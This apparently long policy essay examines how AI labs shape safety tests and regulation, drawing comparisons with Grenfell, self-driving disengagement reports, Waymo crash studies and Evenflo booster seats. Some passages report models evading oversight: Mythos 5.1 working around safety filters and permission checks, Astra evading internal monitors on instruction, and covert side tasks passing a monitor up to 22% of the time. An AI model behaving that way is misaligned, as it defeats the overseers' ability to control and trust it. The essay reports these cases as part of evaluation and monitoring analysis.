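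### How companies influence technical tests

Because developers hold most of the evidence about a test's flaws, a lab can report only the flaws that make the test too harsh and mislead the regulator without lying. It can also send the regulator too much material. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies give an agency so much technical information that hardly anyone else can follow the argument.

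People also move between labs and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move suggests wrongdoing, and an institute that refused to hire anyone from a lab would struggle to find people who could run the tests. But officials who share a lab's assumptions, or hope to work there, may find its objections more convincing than an outsider's.

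Evaluators without legal powers also depend on labs for access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as building cosier relationships with government testing bodies, and presents this as part of an effort to avoid strict rules. The access is valuable whatever the labs' motive, but an institute that could lose it may hesitate to call a lab's favourite test worthless.

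Finally, companies help to write the rules, and whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else has to argue against. None of this requires bribery, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the same of regulatory capture in general.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande looked for such influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mostly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels most often:

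| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers, for example through funding) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (officials deferring to prestigious companies) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

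These are experts' impressions from 17 interviews, so they can't show how often the influence succeeded or whether it harmed the public. The study identifies channels worth watching but doesn't prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Agenda-setting's place at the top of the list is still a useful warning, because a regulator may carefully examine every complaint about a biology test and never notice that nobody has proposed a test for some other danger.

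### Grenfell Tower

The same relationships failed badly in British fire testing. In June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers of the cladding and insulation had deliberately manipulated tests and misled their customers.

Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had known since 2005 that they burned far worse when bent into the "cassette" shape later used on the tower. It kept the test results from the body that certified the product. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards placed at critical points in the test wall. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a test house that the government had privatised in 1997, ran the test. The Inquiry found that BRE had been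 complicit, and BRE's report on the test left out the boards.

Officials had their own evidence from a government-commissioned test in 2001, in which panels with the same kind of plastic core burned violently. The department responsible didn't publish the result, and its guidance continued to accept Class 0, a rating based on small tests that were unsuitable for such panels.

The manufacturers had the best evidence that the official tests gave false reassurance, and strong reasons not to object. A regulator that watches only for companies attacking tests would have missed this. The AI cases below are much less serious, and none involves a finding of fraud.

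### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have regulated models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan with tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The state could have sued over a bad plan before anyone was hurt.

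On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the state assembly that it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. It asked them to abolish the new agency and let companies decide what went into their plans. Under its proposal, the state could act before a disaster only if a company had no plan, didn't follow its plan or lied about it, or if catastrophe was imminent. After a disaster, courts would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company was liable.

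Anthropic wanted lower expectations for "completely precise and independently reproducible" testing procedures. It argued that companies were still learning, so detailed rules might lock the industry into poor methods, and that training could take months, making it impractical to specify every test before training began. It added that its leaders had spent months writing its safety policy, yet the first product launch under that policy still revealed many ambiguities.

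*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, questions both reasons. Labs could settle on a bad method whether or not they published enough detail for others to repeat it. And a company that needs a lot of extra work to write down a repeatable procedure may not be able to carry it out reliably itself.

A commenter there raised a more basic problem with relying on liability. A company with $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage. If its model contributes to damage of $400 billion, it can pay at most

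$5 billion / $400 billion = 1.25%

and the victims bear the rest. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, which were the main reason for the bill. Compulsory insurance could fill some of the gap, if insurers could price the risk.

Lawmakers gave Anthropic roughly half of what it wanted. They abolished the Frontier Model Division, narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", but they kept annual outside audits. The final text also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, "as and when reasonably possible". This was a sensible compromise, because it addressed the complaint about specifying tests months in advance without giving up replication.

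On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new version of the bill probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Other critics had gone much further. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in AI companies, wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's position. Some criticism also came from outside the industry, including from House Science Committee Democrats (2024), although their senior member, Zoe Lofgren, represents part of Silicon Valley. They acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems".

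凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces, in Chinese, a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the original bill had no chance of becoming law, that he had spent weeks working on a compromise, and that other companies had found even the amended version too strict. By his account, Anthropic was trying to get the strongest law it could.

That may be true, but the law California passed contained only part of the bargain. SB 53 closely resembles the first two elements of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, under which companies write their own plans and the state enforces honesty. It lacks the liability clause, which was supposed to make up for the absence of testing rules. Amodei says that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft of SB 53, and that the bill's author had to compromise to win over at least one other large company. The California Assembly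 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded one late change that let developers send the state confidential summaries instead of publishing risk assessments of models they used only internally. A company can therefore propose a fair exchange and still help produce a weaker rule, if lawmakers accept the concession and drop what it was exchanged for.

### Who shaped the EU's Code

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's Code between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the experts published three drafts for comment before the final version.

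Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the experts writing the Code. Providers had their own workshops with these experts, while civil society groups mostly had to submit comments or vote on questions in an online tool. The AI Act partly explains the difference, because Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in drawing up codes, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process".

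The third draft particularly angered the critics by moving large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that such changes rewrote what they had agreed. The change suited the companies, but there was a legal argument for it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. No public record links each change to the comment that prompted it, so outsiders can't tell which argument persuaded the drafters.

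The companies thought they had lost the argument over the Code. In early 2025 Google objected that the draft Code's requirements on outside testing and copyright went beyond the Act, and Meta later refused to sign. The final Code kept outside testing, with exemptions for "similarly safe" models and for signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator. Those exemptions could be a reasonable response to a shortage of evaluators, a concession to lobbying, or quite possibly both. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence shows unequal access but doesn't establish capture.

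### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have required independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. It would have let a lab pay its evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and given evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

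Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, would license them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the evaluators had settled on a bad test, Congress would have had to pass another law to replace it.

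The draft would also have made dangerous models hard to block. The department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would have had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, including the Illinois audit law that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

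Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that some congressional offices had wanted to see the company's public proposals as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the damage thresholds came from California law and promised to narrow the clause that would override state laws. He defended the courts' role as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use its power. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later.

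Amodei admitted in December that the clause on state laws was too broad and that the team should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill. He said he hadn't read it. But he gave a serious argument for involving a court, which 凤凰网 includes in its translation. He argued that an agency free to block any model may become careless and approve too much, and that having to justify its decisions to a judge forces it to work rigorously. Court review can therefore make a rule that sounds lenient strict in practice.

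This is plausible, and it would apply to safety tests too, since an agency that expects to defend a test in court has good reason to validate it. But it only supports making the agency give reasons. It doesn't explain why the court should ignore the evaluator's expertise, or why the draft mentioned only one side of the harm.

### Signs of good faith

Nobody can read a company's motives directly, so a regulator has to look for behaviour that is easier for an honest objector than for one who wants a weaker test. Suppose that half of all objections are honest, and that 80% of the honest ones show a certain sign, compared with 40% of the others. The odds that an objection showing the sign is honest are then

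(0.5 / 0.5) × (0.8 / 0.4) = 2 to 1

or about 67%. That is useful evidence, though a third of the objections showing the sign would still be dishonest.

An honest objector can usually make its case in public. Anthropic's 2024 letters meet this standard reasonably well, because outsiders could read the requests and answer them while the bill was still under discussion. Many readers saw the July letter through a newspaper, though, and some LessWrong users wondered whether it was real. The 2026 draft fails the standard, since the public saw it only through a leak. Within days, outside readers had found problems that Anthropic then promised to fix. During the drafting of the Code, companies objected both in public and in workshops closed to most other participants. Some details of a weapons test have to stay secret, but a company can publish its general complaint and give those details to the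 regulator.

The objection should also come with data and a replacement at least as strict as the original test. In 2024 Anthropic offered experience from its own launches, which is weaker than data but better than a general complaint about innovation. It proposed replacing the test with liability after a disaster, which was no substitute for a test that might prevent one. The 2026 draft did require outside evaluation, which SB 53 doesn't, but it would have overridden the state laws in return. Quartz (2026) reports that in June the company had publicly said state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. When a company's private drafts are available, comparing them with its public promises is a fairly good check.

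The most revealing sign may be whether the company also reports flaws that work in its favour. The Grenfell manufacturers knew of such flaws and concealed them. Anthropic did better when it warned in its August 2024 letter that disclosure alone would let companies adopt very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. It has also supported some rules that would burden it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic split from other companies over a proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

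Regulators could record whether each of a lab's objections would make a test easier or harder to pass. If a test's flaws were equally likely to help or hurt the lab, the chance that ten independent objections would all be to flaws that hurt it would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. The real chance is higher, because a lab looks hardest for flaws that cost it money. Still, a lab that has made ten complaints and never admitted that a test is too easy has probably not told the regulator everything it knows.

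Finally, the company should meet the current rule while it argues for a change. Google signed the Code despite its objections, which counts in its favour. This sign is of little use in the other two AI cases, since SB 1047 and the leaked draft were only proposals. It can also mislead, because a company will readily comply with a test that is too easy.

### When the signs fail

A captured rule can pass all these checks. An industry could publish its objection, fund careful research on the flaw it dislikes, propose a replacement that looks stricter, admit a minor flaw that works in its favour, and follow the old rule until the new one arrives. The replacement might be harder for small rivals to meet and easy for the companies that designed it, which is the kind of capture Stigler described. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports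 that some social media users suspected Anthropic's strategy would hurt open-source competitors. Amodei thinks capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI regulation makes little sense.

Even a company's support for stricter rules is ambiguous. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of an audit bill as a hint that they didn't expect it to be onerous. That inference is reasonable, but no company could show good faith if critics read its opposition to a rule as lobbying and its support as proof that the rule is weak.

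The signs would also become less reliable once companies knew that regulators used them, as Goodhart's law predicts. In the earlier example, if dishonest objectors learned to show the sign 75% of the time, seeing it would raise the probability that an objector is honest only from 50% to about 52%. Regulators should therefore use the signs mainly to decide how closely to check an objection. They still need an independent rerun of the test to decide whether the objection is correct.

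The opposite danger is that regulators become so afraid of capture that they stop listening to developers. Few people outside the labs have trained a frontier model or know how a test behaves during a real launch. Amodei argues that this experience helps Anthropic predict perverse effects that outsiders miss, though he admits that the company has biases. One of its smaller requests in 2024 supports his argument. Anthropic noticed that SB 1047's wording could be read as barring outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. The LessWrong critic, who distrusted much of the letter, had read the bill and missed the problem. If lawmakers had dismissed the letter because of who sent it, they might have passed a law that blocked outside safety testing.

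## What should a lab add when the required test shows too little?

Changing a rule can take years, and a lab that has objected to a test still has to decide in the meantime whether to release its model. It can run the required test as written and add evidence of its own. Because the lab is adding to the required test rather than replacing it, the regulator still gets the result it asked for and can compare that result with other companies'. But the added evidence only helps if it reveals something that the required test misses.

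Suppose the required test catches 60% of dangerous models, and so does the extra one. If the two tests miss models independently of each other, the share that gets past both is

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

so together they catch 84%. If they miss exactly the same models, perhaps because both consist of exam questions, the extra test adds nothing. It also brings false alarms of its own. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and does so independently, the pair flags nearly 10%. A lab should therefore look for a supplement that works differently from the required test, and not just run another benchmark of the same sort.

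### Ways to add evidence

The easiest supplement is often to run the same test again with more effort. Anthropic did this with ExploitBench, the software-exploitation test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes one run in which the model made a single uninterrupted attempt and another in which the testing software prompted it to continue whenever it gave up early. The single-attempt result is easier to compare with earlier results, while the result with prompting comes closer to what a persistent attacker would get.

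A lab can also test the model both with and without its safeguards, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommended. In the paper's small demonstration, on models now long out of date, GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 less than 15% of the time. Testing only knowledge would have rated the two models equally dangerous, while testing only refusals would not have shown how much o1 could help someone who got past them.

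Fixed tasks rarely reveal abilities that nobody thought to test, so some of the extra testing should be open-ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's security experts gave the model a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts supervised but gave no hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Without that second stage, a sceptic could have dismissed the result because the test copy was easier to attack.

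Outside evaluators may notice what a lab's own staff overlook or would rather not see. METR, a private evaluator, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the time the EU's Code gives as an example. It ran three tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also assessed the model's successor, whose card Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

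Other labs do less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers in late 2025 and found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Google used outside testers but did not name them. OpenAI named its testers but kept the final say over which of their findings went into its system cards.

Monitoring a model in use can reveal behaviour too rare for a test to catch. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A test with 500 scenarios would probably have missed behaviour that rare. OpenAI monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and has a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and intervenes in severe cases. But monitoring after release comes too late for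 a harm that only has to happen once. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when researchers told it to.

If a lab can't improve a test in time, it can act as though the result had been worse. Suppose its framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of tasks. The new model solves 42%, and better prompting raised earlier models' scores by about a quarter. The lab should then plan for

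42% × 1.25 = 52.5%

and add the safeguards. Anthropic has been cautious in this way about biology. It finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so it applies the safeguards for a model that could. It also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber filters, knowing that they would block some harmless work. Three weeks later it made a similar choice, which it called temporary, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

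### Tests that labs no longer trust

California requires only summaries of risk assessments. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and both it and OpenAI's card for Astra describe individual tests in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them. They also explain which tests the companies have stopped trusting:

| Test | Problem | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|
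| Designing DNA that evades screening (Anthropic) | The scoring may reject workable designs and accept useless ones | Reported the score with a warning, and plans to drop the test |
| Automated AI research tasks (Anthropic) | Recent models beat the best human scores on many of them | Stopped running them |
| Simulated influence campaign (Anthropic) | Scores seem to have reached the ceiling, and the targets are simulated people | Called the result inconclusive |
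| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | The model may remember old vulnerabilities from training | Reported 100% with a warning, and added a test with newer vulnerabilities |
| Predicting which proteins bind (OpenAI) | A variable's name gave away that each question had one right answer | Reported the score and retired the test |
| SEC-bench Pro, on finding vulnerabilities (OpenAI) | The public grader could not reliably trace an attack to the right flaw | Improved the grader and told the test's maintainer |

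The ExploitBench warning is based on one task, in which OpenAI gave Astra a description of a vulnerability from 2023. Astra failed to exploit it, but then recalled a different vulnerability from 2024 and used that to take control of the program. Memory therefore explains at least part of the perfect score. The new test uses only vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ends, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws during it.

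In that case the company warned that its model might look more dangerous than it was, and still gave it the highest cyber-risk rating. Anthropic's handling of the influence test is easier to question. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation, and Anthropic set the result aside as inconclusive. It had a fair point that the test used simulated people, who may be easier to fool than real ones. But the ceiling on the test's scores is no reason to worry less about a high score, since the model may be even more capable than its score suggests. It would have been more cautious to treat the model as though it might have crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did in biology.

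A lab that drops its saturated tests needs other evidence to replace them. Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's experience of working with Mythos 5.1 when it decided that the model could not replace its researchers. It also used CoBench, an internal test in which the model must find the causes of problems that the company's engineers once solved. This evidence is probably better than a test that every recent model passes, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the company withholds many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up its research.

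### Safety cases

A lab can add a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This explains why a model is safe enough to release, which even a long list of extra results doesn't do. The developer starts from a main claim, for example that releasing the model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, then divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. The developer might argue that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but safeguards keep novices from using it. If the required test is the only evidence that the model lacks the ability, and the test turns out to be flawed, readers can see that the case now depends on the safeguards.

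British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people. AI companies have begun to write something similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about the risk that its models will pursue aims that people did not intend. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

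One of the claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. A few weeks later, the company had to reconsider it. In a test of whether a model can complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded up to 22% of the time. An older model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded 15% of the time against an earlier, weaker monitor. Anthropic decided that the new result did not significantly weaken the claim. Readers may think the increase matters more than Anthropic does, but they can see which claim it affects.

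A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and they treated the work as paperwork. Someone should try to find flaws in a lab's safety case, preferably someone the lab can't overrule.

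### California's disengagement reports

California's experience with self-driving cars shows what can happen when a required number measures too little. Since 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test these cars on public roads to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Every year, journalists divided the miles each company reported driving by its disengagements and ranked the companies.

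California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes the testing reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They left out simulations, private roads, testing in other states and cars operating under a deployment permit, so a company could do much of its difficult testing outside their scope.

The choice of roads alone could reverse a ranking. Imagine two companies with identical software that needs help once every 5,000 miles in a city centre and once every 50,000 miles in a suburb. Each drives 100,000 miles. One does 90% of them in suburbs and should expect

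90,000/50,000 + 10,000/5,000 = 3.8 disengagements

The other does 90% of its driving in the city centre and should expect 18.2. It would look almost five times worse, although it is testing the same software under harder conditions and probably learning more.

Cautious safety drivers also raised the count. A company could improve its ranking by telling them to wait longer before taking over, which would have made the tests more dangerous.

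For 2019, Baidu reported about 18,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 13,000. But Baidu had driven only 108,000 miles in the state, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million. When the figures came out in February 2020, Waymo said publicly that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do and did not distinguish it from its competitors. Kyle Vogt of Cruise, a rival, had made a similar argument the month before. Waymo and Cruise both had commercial reasons to want a different metric, but both ranked near the top on this one, and they kept filing the reports. Waymo then published detailed crash data of its own.

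The state took until 2026 to replace the metric. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV conceded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules became policy with their approval on 28 April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Under their narrower reporting requirement, a company must report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, but it doesn't have to report precautionary takeovers.

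Commenters on the draft had asked for this change, partly to reduce the burden of reporting. It gives companies more discretion, because they must decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or as a precaution. Some of the other new measures leave less to judgement. Companies must report cars that get stuck and, during testing, hard braking on faster roads. The rules define hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies must also report miles driven during testing and deployment, so outsiders can calculate rates.

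The DMV now also asks companies to describe their safety cases. It recognised that no single standard covers automated driving, so companies have to explain which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the argument. They don't have to hand over all the evidence, which can be long and highly technical. The regulator still can't use the new numbers to rank companies that drive on different roads, but it can read them alongside each company's explanation.

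### Waymo's 7.14 million miles

A company that dislikes a metric can try to produce a better one. For example, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano studied 7.14 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, up to October 2023. They counted crashes, an outcome people care about, and compared the rate with that of human drivers in the same areas.

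The comparison was hard to make fair. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal government, while people often don't tell the police about a crash. Comparing the raw figures would make human drivers look too safe. The researchers therefore built their human benchmark from police records and estimates of local traffic, with a correction for crashes that nobody reported. The journal version of the study, published in 2024, gives these rates per million miles:

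| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% lower |
| The police recorded the crash | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% lower |

The injury rate corresponds to about four crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. With so few crashes, chance alone could put Waymo's true rate anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.4 (a 95% interval), but even 1.4 is only half the human rate. The human benchmark could also be wrong, but if the true human rate were a third lower, Waymo's would still be 70% below it. The injury result is therefore fairly robust, although Los Angeles contributed too few miles to support a conclusion by itself.

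The study provides almost no evidence about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would probably have had none in 7.14 million miles either. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was lower than theirs.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the study to illustrate a tension between access and independence. Only Waymo had the detailed mileage data that made the comparison possible, but it also had a great deal to gain from the result. It filed the crash reports, supplied the mileage and employed the researchers who chose the benchmark. Lin and colleagues don't conclude that such a study is invalid, but they ask the operator to be open about its definitions and assumptions, and want independent researchers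 to repeat the work where possible.

Waymo has partly done this by publishing data that others can download. A later study of 25.3 million miles took its human benchmark from the insurance claims of Swiss Re, a large insurer, and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars. Waymo staff were among its authors too, but the company no longer controlled both the data on its cars and the human benchmark.

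AI labs could publish similar studies of harm per million conversations, though they would face two extra difficulties. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often people without AI try to make a weapon or break into a company. Waymo's evidence also came from cars already on the road, whereas the required tests are supposed to inform the decision to release a model.

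### Evenflo's side-impact test

Waymo's extra evidence was much better than the official count, but a company's own test can also be worse than no test. For example, the American child-seat maker Evenflo sold a booster seat called the Big Kid as "side impact tested". Federal rules required a frontal-crash test but no side-impact test, although in 2000 Congress had told the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to create one. ProPublica's *House Subcommittee Says Proposed Booster Seat Safety Rules Fall Short* explains that Evenflo could therefore invent its own side-impact test and announce that its seats had passed.

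An Evenflo booster seat failed the test only if the dummy ended up on the floor or the booster broke apart. In February 2020, ProPublica's *Evenflo, Maker of the Big Kid Booster Seat, Put Profits Over Child* reported on internal videos in which the crash threw child-sized dummies far out of their shoulder belts. The seats passed, although Evenflo's top booster-seat engineer admitted under oath that a real child who moved that way could suffer catastrophic injuries or die.

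Evenflo replied that the seats passed because they performed as designed, according to The Independent's *Booster seat brand raises safety concerns after video of dummy being thrown*. Alisa Baer, a doctor and car-seat specialist, found much of ProPublica's reporting factually correct but objected, in *The Car Seat Lady's Response to ProPublica's Booster Article*, that it left out a lot of evidence and oversimplified a complex subject. The videos show that the pass mark had little to do with whether a child would be hurt, though they don't show that the Big Kid was worse than other boosters or than a seat belt alone.

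The federal frontal test also had flaws, including an outdated vehicle seat. But it set limits on how far the dummy's head could move and on the forces on its head and chest, and every manufacturer had to meet the same limits. It was therefore better evidence about frontal crashes than Evenflo's test was about side impacts. A parent who read "side impact tested" would probably have assumed that Evenflo's test was at least as good as the federal one.

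The same could happen when a developer advertises an AI model as "tested for biological risk". A lab that adds a test should publish the pass mark before running it, explain what a failing model would do, and show that at least one bad model fails. Evenflo would have struggled to meet the last requirement with its test.

### Reporting a score with its defect

A lab that knows a required test is flawed should report the official score unchanged and put the defect right beside it. Customers and journalists copy numbers out of tables, and a warning forty pages later will not travel with them. A useful warning also explains which way the flaw pushes the score, since "interpret with caution" gives the reader nothing to work with. For GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench result, an entry might read:

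*100%, the maximum. The model may have remembered some vulnerabilities from training, so the score may overstate its skill. It cannot show whether a later model is better. On vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ends, it took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.*

A lab can give an official the required number along with the reason to doubt it, the conclusion it can't support, and better evidence. If the official form has no room for an explanation, the lab can attach a letter. It can use the same wording in its advertising.

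*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a longer checklist for chemical and biological tests, developed with input from 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A lab should report how many questions the test had, which version of the model took it, which safeguards were on, how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the score is. It should also state which results would have changed its conclusion, and describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. Where the details could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the lab give them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

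The checklist grades only the reporting, so a lab could get full marks for clearly describing a worthless test, though a clear description would at least make it easier to see that the test is worthless. Labs can also correct a score after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's results on a set of medical questions nineteen days after release because it had set up the test incorrectly, and it noted the change at the top of the card.

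### What extra testing costs

The computing for some supplements is cheap. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the model had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. The company ran it eight times under each of five conditions, with up to 24 hours on one specialised chip each time. That makes at most

8 × 5 × 24 = 960 chip-hours

or less than $3,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour, plus the cost of running the model itself. Tests that involve people cost much more. One of Anthropic's exercises paired biologists who had PhDs with specialists in using AI models for 16 hours, and independent experts then graded their plans. Few people have the right expertise, and an expert who spends a week on a pointless required test can't spend it on a better one.

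A lab should therefore ask whether any plausible result of an extra test would change its decision. Anthropic skips some of the most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is sensible if someone outside the company can question which models it puts in that category. If the required test uses up the experts' time, the lab can tell the regulator how many hours it took and which tests it displaced. Those details support changing the rule better than a general complaint about burdens.

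More thorough testing also makes a lab look worse. If two developers' models each have 20 serious flaws, and one developer's tests find 30% of them while the other's find 60%, the first will publish 6 flaws and the second 12. The more careful company then appears to have the more dangerous model. Counts of published flaws have the same weakness as counts of disengagements, and regulators and journalists should not rank labs by how many flaws they publish.

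Each finding can also create legal risk. A lab that has written down that its model helps with cyberattacks can't later claim it didn't know. If it releases the model and someone uses it in an attack, the victims' lawyers will ask for the document. A company lawyer might therefore advise against running a test that could produce such a finding.

Rivals that test less can launch sooner and block fewer harmless requests. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a cyber request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older and weaker model, which a paying customer may well resent. Anthropic can accept this disadvantage for a while, but it grows if competitors with similar models don't do the same. Requiring every lab to run good supplementary tests would remove the disadvantage, but those tests would then have the same problems as other required tests.

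### Should the law protect voluntary findings?

Regulators can reduce the legal risk by lowering penalties for companies that look for problems and report them. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done this since the 1990s. If a company discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, normally within 60 days, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine. It can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

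There is some evidence that this works. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that facilities which reported their own violations tended to comply better afterwards. In an earlier study, they found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Leniency therefore seems to work best when violators also face a real chance of getting caught, which the AI Office, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, may struggle to provide.

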